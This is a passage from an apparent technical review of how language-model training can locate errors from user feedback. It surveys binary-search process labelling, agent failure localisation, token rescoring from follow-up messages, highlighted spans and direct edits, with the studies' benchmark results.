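The missing information can be measured in bits. Answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely takes one bit, and identifying one of five equally likely steps takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The complaint provides none of this information. Knowing which steps the model tends to get wrong can help a little. If step 2 has a 40% chance of containing the error and steps 1, 3 and 4 have 20% each, about 1.9 bits are missing, but that knowledge was available to the system before the user complained.

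Users may notice some errors more easily than others. Suppose they complain about 90% of errors made in the final line, step 5, and 50% of errors made earlier. A complaint then raises the probability that the error is in step 5 from 0.2 to 0.31 and lowers the probability for each other step to 0.17. In the pen example, this shift is in the wrong direction because the model made the error in step 2, although the wrong price appears in step 5.

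More detailed replies rule out some of the steps. In the table, we assume that the user is right and that the remaining steps are equally likely to contain the error.

| User's reply | Where the first error could be | Information still missing |
|---|---|---|
| "That's wrong." | Steps 1 to 5 | 2.3 bits |
| "The discount should be £14.40." | Steps 1 to 3 | 1.6 bits |
| "It should be £72 before the discount." | Steps 1 and 2 | 1 bit |
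| "36 × 2 isn't 62." | Step 2 | None |

The reply about the discount refers to a number in step 3, but step 3 correctly takes 20% of 62. Even a user who objects to a particular number may be objecting to a consequence of an earlier error.

### Searching with many verdicts

A system can use several verdicts to locate an error that it couldn't locate from one, if the verdicts are on different answers with the same opening steps. The system cuts the wrong answer off after some step and has the model finish it several times. If some of the new endings are right, the opening steps, or prefix, are probably sound.

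Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used this idea in an algorithm called OmegaPRM. They wanted labelled steps for training a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The search works by halves:

1. Keep the first half of the wrong solution and delete the rest.
2. Have the model complete it eight times, and compare each result with the known correct answer.
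3. If any completion is right, look for the error in the second half. If none is, look in the first half.
4. Repeat with the suspect half until only one step is left.

For the pens, the system might first keep steps 1 and 2. All eight completions would probably work from 62 and get the wrong price. The system would then keep only step 1, and most completions would reach £57.60, so the error must be in step 2. This search needs 16 completions, compared with 40 if the system tested all five prefixes. With M steps and k completions per test, binary search takes about k·log₂ M completions, while testing every step takes k·M. For a 16-step solution with eight completions per test, that is about 32 completions instead of 128.

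The method assumes that every test result is correct, and a wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes two ways tests go wrong. A sound prefix fails if the model can't finish the problem from there. If each completion has a 50% chance of success, all eight fail only 0.4% of the time, but if the chance is 10%, all eight fail 43% of the time. A faulty prefix can also pass, because the model may notice the mistake later and correct it.

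Such errors affect the models that learn from these labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on labels from sampled completions were much worse at locating wrong steps than a model trained on a smaller set of human labels. Luo and colleagues had found their own OmegaPRM labels better than the same human labels, but they tested process reward models by using them to weight a vote among 64 answers to competition maths problems. A model can help to choose a good answer in this way without identifying exactly where the bad ones went wrong. The vote was right 69.4% of the time with the OmegaPRM labels, 67.6% with the human labels and 67.2% with no weighting.

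### Failures without a single faulty step

Some failures have no single location. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which solve a programming task by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. They repeatedly restarted the agent from points along 47 failed runs and used the task's tests to estimate its chance of success from each point. They counted the step where that chance fell most as the decisive one.

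In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, with no single step responsible for half of the loss. The search also required many continuations, averaging 331 per run, including about 55 that only checked where AI judges had placed the mistake. When the researchers simulated the search without those checks, it found the exact decisive step in 28% of repeats and came within three steps in 47%.

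The decisive step also need not be an error in the usual sense. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6, which was a reasonable thing to do, but it turned to the wrong part of the program. Its success rate fell from 9 out of 32 continuations to none. Someone reading the transcript would more likely notice the faulty edit that came later. The four main AI judges named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. The researchers tested some of the steps the judges named, and at about two thirds of those, the agent's chance of success did not fall.

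Measuring where a run went wrong was more useful than asking a judge. Shen and colleagues calculated what would happen if the agent abandoned a failing run and restarted the task with its remaining steps. Restarting at the measured point, once a fresh start had become clearly more promising than continuing, raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, whereas restarting at the step a judge had named lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the measurement-based rule never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes open-source software that works on the same principle, resampling a step and measuring how much the outcomes change.

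### Why one user can't supply the verdicts

A search by halves would require the user to judge 16 answers to find one mistake in a five-step sum, which few users would have the patience to do.

The user's mistakes would also make the search less reliable. A prefix passes if any of its eight completions is judged right, so a user who accepts 5% of wrong answers would let a faulty prefix pass 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸), and one who accepts 40% would let it pass 98% of the time.

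If the user states the right answer, such as "It should be £57.60", a program can compare every completion with that figure without further input from the user. The user already has the price by then, but the developer may still want to know which step failed. This comparison works only when a program can check the answer. Luo and colleagues note that their method needs a known correct answer and doesn't yet suit open-ended tasks.

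### What many users can reveal together

When many people ask similar questions, the model's answers vary and so do the complaints. A developer can compare the complaint rates of answers that contain a given step and answers that don't. Suppose a share w of the answers containing the step are wrong. If users complain about a share s of wrong answers and a share f of right ones, the complaint rate for those answers is

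f + (s − f)·w

If users complain about 60% of wrong answers (s) and 5% of correct ones (f), complaints would follow 60% of the answers containing "36 × 2 = 62", assuming all of those are wrong, and 10.5% of the other answers, assuming a tenth of those are wrong. A few dozen answers of each kind would be enough to show the difference.

Comparing complaint rates can't always separate an error from its consequences. The error "36 × 2 = 62" and the later step "20% of 62 is 12.40" occur in the same answers, so they have the same complaint rate. Searching by prefixes avoids this because it keeps the start of the answer the same and varies the rest.

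Real questions are seldom similar enough for such direct comparisons, but a model can learn from verdicts on many different answers. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to check solutions. The model reasons in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Training rewards only a correct final verdict, but the step labels also improve because checking the steps carefully tends to produce better verdicts.

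Training on only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, from 60.3 to 85.2. ProcessBench tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a maths solution or recognise that there is none. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus scored about 79 without special training, and OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9.

The 3,200 labels contain at most one bit per solution, so they can't have supplied all the information about where the errors were. Most of it must come from the model's own ability to read a solution and check its arithmetic, which the training strengthens. In a test with another version of the model, training raised the score by 13.9 points when the model reasoned in writing and by 0.7 when it gave only labels.

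Fan and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true validity of each step, D whether the whole solution is right, and R what the model has represented about the problem and solution before it reasons. If the final verdict is wrong with probability Pₑ, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information the reasoning contains about the steps. The right side contains the initial uncertainty about the outcome, the uncertainty corresponding to the verdict's error rate, and the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew which steps were valid. Accurate verdicts on hard cases therefore require reasoning that contains some information about the steps.

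But D has only two values, so the right side cannot exceed one bit. Reasoning that showed only that some step was wrong, not which one, could satisfy the inequality. The evidence that this training improves localisation is therefore experimental, and it is mixed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at judging whole solutions, while its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. On agent tasks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail because it left out an action, even if none of the steps it took was clearly wrong.

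All these labels were ground truth. Users would raise some false alarms and miss some errors, and Fan and colleagues did not test how much of either the method can tolerate.

Whole-answer verdicts may reveal more about individual steps than early experiments suggested. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that labels on individual steps trained better reward models than labels on whole answers, at every amount of data tested. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well, reinforcement learning from whole-answer verdicts is statistically no harder than learning from step verdicts, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. That factor can still be large, since if it grew with the square of the number of steps, it would be 25 for a five-step sum and 2,500 for a 50-step agent run.

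### Four levels of feedback on the same errors

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much each extra detail in the feedback helps a model revise a faulty answer. They started with OpenAI o3's answers to 500 difficult requests, including programming, maths and logic problems. Gemini-3-Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer by swapping a cause with its effect, removing an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition.

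Gemini-3-Flash also wrote three complaints about each faulty answer, in the style of a hurried user. For a reversed condition, the instructions suggested "Wrong logic" to indicate that a problem exists, "Check your if statement" to name the problem, and "It should be True, not False" to give the fix.

Gemini-3-Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers, with or without a complaint. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, judged whether each revision had made the known fix. The table also shows how much each kind of feedback reduced failures, as calculated from the success rates.

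| Feedback | Gemini-3-Flash, errors fixed | Fewer failures | Qwen3-8B, errors fixed | Fewer failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | – | 49.2% | – |
| A problem exists | 89.7% | 25% | 59.5% | 20% |
| The problem named | 92.8% | 47% | 65.85% | 33% |
| The fix given | 95.6% | 68% | 80.8% | 62% |

Gemini-3-Flash found and fixed most of the errors even without feedback. The instructions for that condition already told it to identify gaps and inaccuracies, so feedback saying only that a problem existed helped just a little. It may have helped because the model no longer had to decide whether there was an error and only had to find it.

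Some of these bare complaints also indicated what kind of error to look for. The suggested examples included "Incomplete" for a missing detail and "Wrong logic" for a reversed condition. A plain thumbs-down might therefore have helped less.

Qwen3-8B gained about 6 points when the user named the problem instead of just saying that one existed, and another 15 when the user gave the fix. Much of its difficulty seems to have been working out what to write, even after the user had pointed to the problem.

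The two weaker kinds of feedback were measured less precisely because the researchers tested them on only 100 requests for each type of error. A separate breakdown for Gemini-3-Flash shows lower success rates but the same ranking: 81.7% without feedback, 84.9% when the model was told only that a problem existed, and 90.9% when it was told what the problem was. For swapped causes and effects, the success rate fell from 84.8% without feedback to 79.6% when the model was told only that a problem existed, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

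The researchers also tested 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after removing those that seemed to reflect personal wishes. Seeing the complaint raised Gemini-3-Flash's success rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen3-8B's from 26% to 53%. A revision counted as successful if it did what the user had asked for, so a model that saw the complaint had an advantage over one that had to guess what the user disliked.

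### Fresh answers compared with answers that use the complaint

An earlier study by Liu and colleagues found much less benefit in real complaints. They took 1,000 conversations from LMSYS and 1,000 from WildChat in which a user had reacted negatively to an answer, and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each answer. It wrote one from the user's original message alone, and the other from that message, the rejected answer and the complaint.

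A reward model, which scores how good an answer is, then compared the answers. In one condition its input included both the original request and the user's complaint, and in the other only the request. The table shows how often the answer named first in each row won.

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
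| Fresh answer against the rejected one | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Answer using the complaint against the rejected one | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Answer using the complaint against the fresh one | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

Hiding the complaint from the reward model puts answers that use the complaint at a disadvantage. A vegan recipe, for example, will look unnecessarily restrictive next to a request that mentions only pasta. But even when the reward model was given the complaint, the answers that used it won slightly less than half the time.

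One reason may be that GPT-4o-mini was correcting other models' mistakes. Most of the LMSYS answers came from Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model. A complaint about an error that GPT-4o-mini would not have made is of little use to it, but the rejected answer may still influence what it writes.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small open models on 20,000 replacement answers of each kind. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks, but the scales differ.

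| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, fresh | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, using the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, fresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on answers that used the complaint gave better MT-Bench results in three of the four comparisons and equal results in the fourth. On WildBench, it gave worse results in every comparison, and Vicuna-7B scored lower than it had before training. The researchers suggest that WildBench's long, precise requests leave less for a model to guess. A model that learns to anticipate unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely.

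Complaints did not reliably show which messages to train on. On WildBench, training on new answers to randomly chosen messages worked at least as well as using messages whose first answer had drawn a complaint. On MT-Bench, choosing messages by complaint slightly helped Vicuna-7B and slightly hurt Mistral-7B.

### Judges that miss the fix

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that such results are disappointing because automatic judges often fail to recognise a real fix. To test this, they selected cases in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the one made without feedback had not. They then had Gemini-3.1-Pro choose the better revision without seeing the complaint.

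| Revising model | Planted errors, fixed answer preferred | Real complaints, fixed answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54.6% of 205 | 34.0% of 215 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% of 574 | 54.0% of 274 |

For real complaints about answers that Gemini-3-Flash had revised, the judge preferred the unfixed answer 62.8% of the time and called the rest a tie.

The judge could usually detect an error when little else differed between two texts. It chose o3's original answers over nearly identical versions with a planted error at least 96% of the time. Revisions can change much more, and those made without feedback had a larger share of changes to style and formatting. These changes may have led the judge to overlook the error that remained.

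Judges also seem to have trouble with problems that models have trouble fixing. When Gemini-3-Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it picked the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for errors that Qwen3-8B had fixed without feedback, and 72.2% of the time for errors that Qwen3-8B had fixed only with feedback.

The evidence is weakest for real conversations. A model also decided which revisions counted as fixed, and human annotators who checked samples of its decisions agreed with it far less on real complaints (Cohen's kappa of 0.24) than on planted errors (0.81). If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, they agreed on about 62% and 90% of cases respectively. Some revisions labelled as fixed may not have been, and the judge may have been right to reject them. The 54.6% for planted errors is therefore better evidence of a blind spot than the 34% for real complaints.

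The explanation may apply to Liu and colleagues' results, since they used a reward model to compare answers and GPT-4 to score the trained models. But nobody has checked which of their answers fixed the user's problem. In one condition, they also gave the reward model the user's complaint, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues never gave their judge, and the comparison still showed no advantage.

### Why a bare trigger won elsewhere

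In Li and colleagues' experiments, models did better when they answered the original prompt again than when they received their wrong answer and a notice that it contained errors. This is compatible with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finding that even a bare complaint helps, because that study compared revision with and without a complaint and never tested a fresh answer. A complaint could make revision more successful and still leave it less successful than starting again.

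The tasks also favoured different methods. Li and colleagues used short maths problems and programming tasks, where starting over loses little good work and the model's own faulty reasoning can mislead it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted one small error in a long answer from a strong model. Qwen3-8B probably could not have written most of those answers, so it had much to gain from keeping the text and changing one detail.

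Model size may also matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B, which is within the range of sizes Li and colleagues tested, benefited more from feedback than Gemini-3-Flash did.

The notice in Li and colleagues' comparison didn't include the error's location, so the result doesn't show that a model should ignore a user who names the problem. In Stechly and colleagues' tests, pointing out the first error helped a great deal on one kind of planning problem. To find out when a complaint is worth showing to the model, researchers would need to start from the same wrong answers and compare a fresh answer, a revision without the complaint and a revision with it, which none of these studies did.

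## Finding the faulty words from follow-up messages, marked spans and edits

A single user response can sometimes locate an error without a search through many verdicts. A system can infer the location from the user's next message, which requires no extra effort from the user. It can also ask the user to highlight the faulty passage, which takes more effort, or to rewrite it, which takes the most.

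### Rescoring an answer after the user's reply

A language model can compute the probability of any text, including an answer it has already given. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this to find the words that a user's next message counts against. They compute the probability of each token in the old answer twice, without the message and then with it. The score of token yᵢ is

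Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives, x is the conversation before the answer, o is the user's next message, and y₁…yᵢ₋₁ are the earlier tokens of the answer. A negative score means that the message made the token less likely, and the method treats such tokens as faulty.

For the second computation, the researchers put the follow-up message before the answer. They add it to the original request, label it as a future user message, and tell the model to use it as a guide. The model then rescores the old answer given this expanded request, without generating new text.

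In one of their examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?", the model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies "I said YES or NO only". The table shows what the scores might be, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.07 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
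| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.93 | +0.03 |

The comma has the lowest score because the answer should have ended there. The words after it are just as unwanted, but each word's probability depends on the tokens before it. Once the answer reads "YES, water is", the next word will probably be "wet" whatever the user said. The score can therefore separate the point where an answer goes wrong from the text that follows from it, much as in the pen calculation, where step 2 contains the error and the later steps use its wrong number.

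The result depends on whether the message identifies the error. "36 × 2 isn't 62" should sharply lower the probability of 62. A bare "that's wrong" doesn't indicate which step is wrong, so any fall in the probability of 62 would have to come from the model's own arithmetic.

### Training on the scores

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the scores to improve future answers and leave the current one as it is. Their training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), changes the model's weights in the direction

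Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The gradient ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would most increase a token's log-probability. The update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the size of the score. In the example, the model would learn to stop after "YES". On average, this is equivalent to training the model to make the same predictions without the user's message as it would have made with the message.

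The researchers took about 20,000 WildChat conversations that earlier work had selected because they seemed to contain feedback. Around 6,000 had no second user message, and the other 14,000 provided about 50,000 user replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models being trained learned from complaints about other models' output.

The table shows each model's scores before and after training. AlpacaEval compares the general quality of answers, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The hard prompts in ArenaHard are maths and coding tasks.

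| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

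Qwen3-4B had both the largest gain, on AlpacaEval, and the clearest loss, from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard prompts. The researchers suggest that smaller models interpret users' messages less reliably. They give no margins of error for these scores, and many of the other changes are small.

Selecting conversations that contained feedback helped. When Qwen3-8B trained on an equally large random sample of WildChat, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7 and its score on hard prompts fell to 13.4. The gains didn't come from copying the logged answers, because training Qwen3-4B to imitate them cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Benchmark scores are only indirect evidence that the method finds the right words, since they don't measure which tokens it penalised.

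### Replies unrelated to the answer

SDPO has no separate complaint detector, so it also scores answers against messages that contain no feedback. To see the effect, Kleine Buening and colleagues coloured the tokens of 24 answers by their scores from Qwen3-8B. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" had strongly negative scores. When another user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the scores were close to zero throughout.

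A change of subject sometimes led to slightly positive scores, especially for tokens the model had been unsure about, so a user who gives up on a bad answer and asks about something else could slightly reinforce it. The researchers chose the examples as illustrations, so we can't tell how often this happens.

A negative score needn't indicate an error. In the email, "Hey" was only too informal for what the user now wanted. SDPO can quickly teach a model such preferences. In a test with simulated users who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. The researchers warn that the method can't distinguish an ordinary user from one trying to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

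### The model still interprets the complaint

The user writes the message, but the model determines from it which words are faulty. One could object that this still relies on the model's own judgement, which external feedback was meant to replace.

The example about water shows how much the model has to interpret the user's message. If it only had to predict which answers would draw the reply "I said YES or NO only", it should assign a higher probability to long answers, and so to the comma. The comma's probability should fall only if the model treats the message as guidance, as the prompt instructs, and infers what the user would have preferred.

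Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether this kind of rescoring finds known errors. They collected wrong solutions to logic puzzles and maths problems and had AI judges identify the faulty sentences. The models then rescored their solutions with extra text in view, either a correct solution or a critique that quoted each faulty sentence and explained the mistake.

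The researchers measured correction with the same log-probability difference that SDPO uses. They measured localisation by how much the extra text changed the model's predictions for all possible next tokens. The table shows how many standard deviations each measure rises or falls just after the first error, compared with error-free parts of the same solution. A useful signal has positive localisation and negative correction.

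| Text shown to Qwen3-1.7B | Localisation, logic puzzles | Correction, logic puzzles | Localisation, hardest maths | Correction, hardest maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.78 | −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.07 |

The critics found many of the errors using the same correct solution, so it contained enough information to locate them. Rescoring failed to use that information because it doesn't compare the two solutions to find where they differ. Similarly, a user who replies "It should be £57.60" might do little to lower the probability of 62, while one who explains the multiplication error has already located it. This is an inference, since the researchers didn't test messages from users.

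They also tested the two parts of GPT-5.2's critiques, the quotation and the explanation, separately. The quotation contributed most to localisation, and the explanation contributed most to correction. On the logic puzzles, the correction score was −0.62 with both parts, −0.47 with only the explanation and −0.16 with only the quotation. With the larger Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, the quotation alone made the faulty words more likely (+0.21), perhaps because the quotation repeated them in the prompt.

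Even feedback with an explanation can produce useless scores. In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a helpful and a misleading comment on each solution to a set of competition maths problems. The researchers scored tokens by how much more likely the helpful comment made them. The average score ranked a right solution above a wrong one 50.5% of the time, no better than chance, although an AI judge with the same information chose the better solution about 94% of the time. On biology questions, a score based on the correct answer ranked the right solution higher 81% to 92% of the time.

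Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a comment written about a particular answer may share the answer's wording, so the score may reflect this overlap instead of correctness. Users' replies have the same weakness because people write them after reading the answer. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in a coding example, where stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" scored as highly as words specific to the problem. They reduce it by subtracting part of the log-probability that each token would have with the same feedback but an unrelated question.

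But the evidence comes from the user, even though the model interprets it. Without a user message, the two probabilities in the formula are identical and every score is log 1, or zero. The model therefore can't mark an answer as wrong unprompted, as it can in self-critique, and two users who object to different things will produce different scores for the same answer. A weak model may still flag the wrong words, and a false alarm may lower the probability of correct ones.

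Training can also improve the interpretation of feedback. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* that rescoring with feedback from software tools brought only modest gains for agents. When they also trained Qwen3-8B to predict that feedback, its success rate on customer-service tasks was 6.4 points higher than with rescoring alone.

### Marked spans

If the user highlights the faulty passage, the model no longer has to infer its location. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), using long answers about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each question. Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and chose reasons from a list, such as wordiness or factual error. They also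 said which answer was better.

Across 277 answers, the annotators marked 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones. The researchers count about 115,000 highlighted words, which averages about 80 words per highlight, so many highlights must have covered several sentences.

Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers when they highlighted passages and gave reasons, only 36 seconds more than the 419 they spent when they just chose the better answer. They had to read both answers carefully either way. Highlighting would probably seem a bigger burden to a chat user who would otherwise just press a thumbs-down button.

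Annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all about the exact passages and reasons. The researchers don't see this as active disagreement, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might have accepted each other's marks. Still, one person's highlights are not a full list of an answer's faults.

Llama then used the highlights to revise its answers, rewriting one disliked passage at a time from left to right. At each step it produced the whole answer again, and it could adjust the surrounding text so that the result read smoothly. If a step changed several separate places, a program rejected the sequence and the model tried again. An answer with five disliked passages therefore had six versions, counting the original.

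The researchers trained Llama to prefer later versions to earlier ones, and compared this with ordinary training on the annotators' choices between two answers. Human judges then compared the answers the trained models gave to 40 new questions, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 |
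| Final rewrites, to imitate | – | 1377 |
| Better and worse of two original answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first rewrite | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Successive versions, sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Successive versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The best model leads ordinary preference training by 169 points, so judges would be expected to prefer its answers about 73% of the time. With only 263 human comparisons, the differences between the last four rows could be due to chance.

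No model was trained on rewrites that Llama made without the highlights, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the highlights and how much came from having Llama revise its answers. The judges also rated the trained models' new answers, so their ratings don't show whether each rewrite fixed what the annotator disliked.

### Direct edits

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user correct the faulty passage directly and delete any later text that depends on it. The model then continues from there. In the pens example, the user would change 62 to 72 in step 2 and delete steps 3 to 5. The model would then continue from "36 × 2 = 72", with no wrong number left in its context. With backtracking, the model would have to redo step 2 itself.

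The method is meant to avoid three failures when users send corrections as ordinary messages. The model may spoil something that was right, ignore the correction and repeat its mistake, or make the correction and then introduce new errors in later steps.

Choi and colleagues measured these failures with ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine who lives in each house, what they drink and so on. Each puzzle has one solution, so a program can check every cell of the answer grid. After each attempt, the model received up to four corrections, such as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". The researchers then compared each answer with the previous one.

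| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Spoiling what was right | Correctness-preserving ratio: the share of correct cells that stay correct |
| Ignoring the correction | Feedback acceptance ratio: the share of cells named in the feedback that become correct |
| Reasoning badly afterwards | Correction-through-reasoning ratio: the share of wrong cells not named in the feedback that become correct |

With ordinary messages, three small models kept more than 90% of their correct cells from one answer to the next. But they accepted fewer corrections as the conversation went on, and the share of unmentioned errors they fixed eventually fell below 10%. With direct edits, they accepted more corrections in later rounds and fixed more of the unmentioned errors in every round. After nine rounds, Qwen2.5-7B had solved 92.2% of the puzzles with edits and 69.0% with messages.

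The experiments on other tasks used GPT-5-mini in place of a user. It had the right answer and wrote a critique that identified the earliest serious error and explained how to fix it, without giving the final answer. The model received this critique as a message in one condition, while in the other GPT-5-mini used it to edit the model's answer. The table shows the share of problems solved in competition maths (MATH-hard) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

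| Model and questions | First answer | One message | One edit | Nine rounds of messages | Nine rounds of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-hard | 55.0% | 68.4% | 71.4% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, MATH-hard | 49.2% | 60.6% | 62.6% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-hard | 14.8% | 34.0% | 36.6% | 75.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 10.3% | 17.5% | 25.4% | 46.0% | 69.0% |
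| Gemma-3-4B, GPQA | 5.6% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 4.0% | 8.7% | 15.1% | 43.7% | 61.9% |

Edits did better than messages throughout, but the difference was much smaller after one correction than after nine, and few users would correct the same answer nine times. The advantage was also smaller in larger models. After four rounds, Gemma-3-27B had solved 92.4% of the MATH-hard problems with edits and 91.0% with messages.

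Part of the advantage may come from a stronger model writing part of the answer. To separate this effect from that of continuing the text directly, the researchers sent the edited answer to the model as an ordinary message, with the full conversation still in context. On GPQA, this raised Qwen's final score from 46.0% to 61.1%, while continuing directly raised it to 69.0%. For Gemma, the edited text alone accounted for nearly all of the gain. On MATH-hard, sending the edited text as a message didn't help Qwen.

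Including a fix in the feedback mattered even more than locating the error. Qwen's final GPQA score was 69.0% with edits and 46.0% with messages when the feedback included a fix, but 23.0% and 15.9% when it only identified the faulty part.

In a user study, 15 people who had written academic papers refined Gemma-3-27B's summaries of papers they knew. They rated edits above messages on all five questions, with the biggest difference in how tiring the work was. They gave the highest ratings to having both options. Some participants used messages to restructure the summary and then edited the details. When editing, people couldn't easily use the model's drafting ability for passages they didn't know how to fix themselves.

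In-place feedback also needs a service that lets a model continue a partly written answer. Choi and colleagues tested only open models because, they say, most commercial providers don't offer this.

### Effort, precision and mistakes by the user

| Method | What the user does | How precise the location is | What can happen if the user picks the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message | Types a reply | A score for each token, but it depends on the message and the model's interpretation | The model may still infer the real error, or may penalise correct words |
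| Marked span | Highlights a passage and gives a reason | A passage, often several sentences long | The model rewrites a good passage and leaves the error in place |
| Direct edit | Rewrites the faulty words and deletes what depends on them | The exact words, with a replacement | The model continues from text that is still wrong |

In the pen calculation, for example, suppose the user knows that the discount should be £14.40 but wrongly blames step 3, which correctly takes 20% of 62. If the user types "The discount should be £14.40", the model can work out that this is 20% of 72 and trace the error to step 2. If the user highlights step 3 instead, the model may find nothing wrong with it, although the reason the user gives might lead it back to step 2.

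An edit is riskier. If the user changes 12.40 to 14.40 in step 3 and deletes the last two steps, the model may continue with 62 − 14.40 = 47.60. The price is then £10 too low, compared with £8 in the original answer.

None of the three studies tested what happens when people point to the wrong place. Choi and colleagues had another model check a sample of GPT-5-mini's edits to MATH-hard answers, and it judged only 40.6% appropriate. Most of the others fixed only part of the problem or deleted too much, and only 2.4% misapplied the feedback. Edits can therefore help even when they are clumsy, but the experiment provides little evidence about edits in the wrong place.

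A user who makes a bad edit will see the £47.60 straight away and can undo the change. With SDPO, users never see the token scores, so a misplaced penalty may go unnoticed until the model's later answers get worse.

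## Whether models make the correction they are told to make

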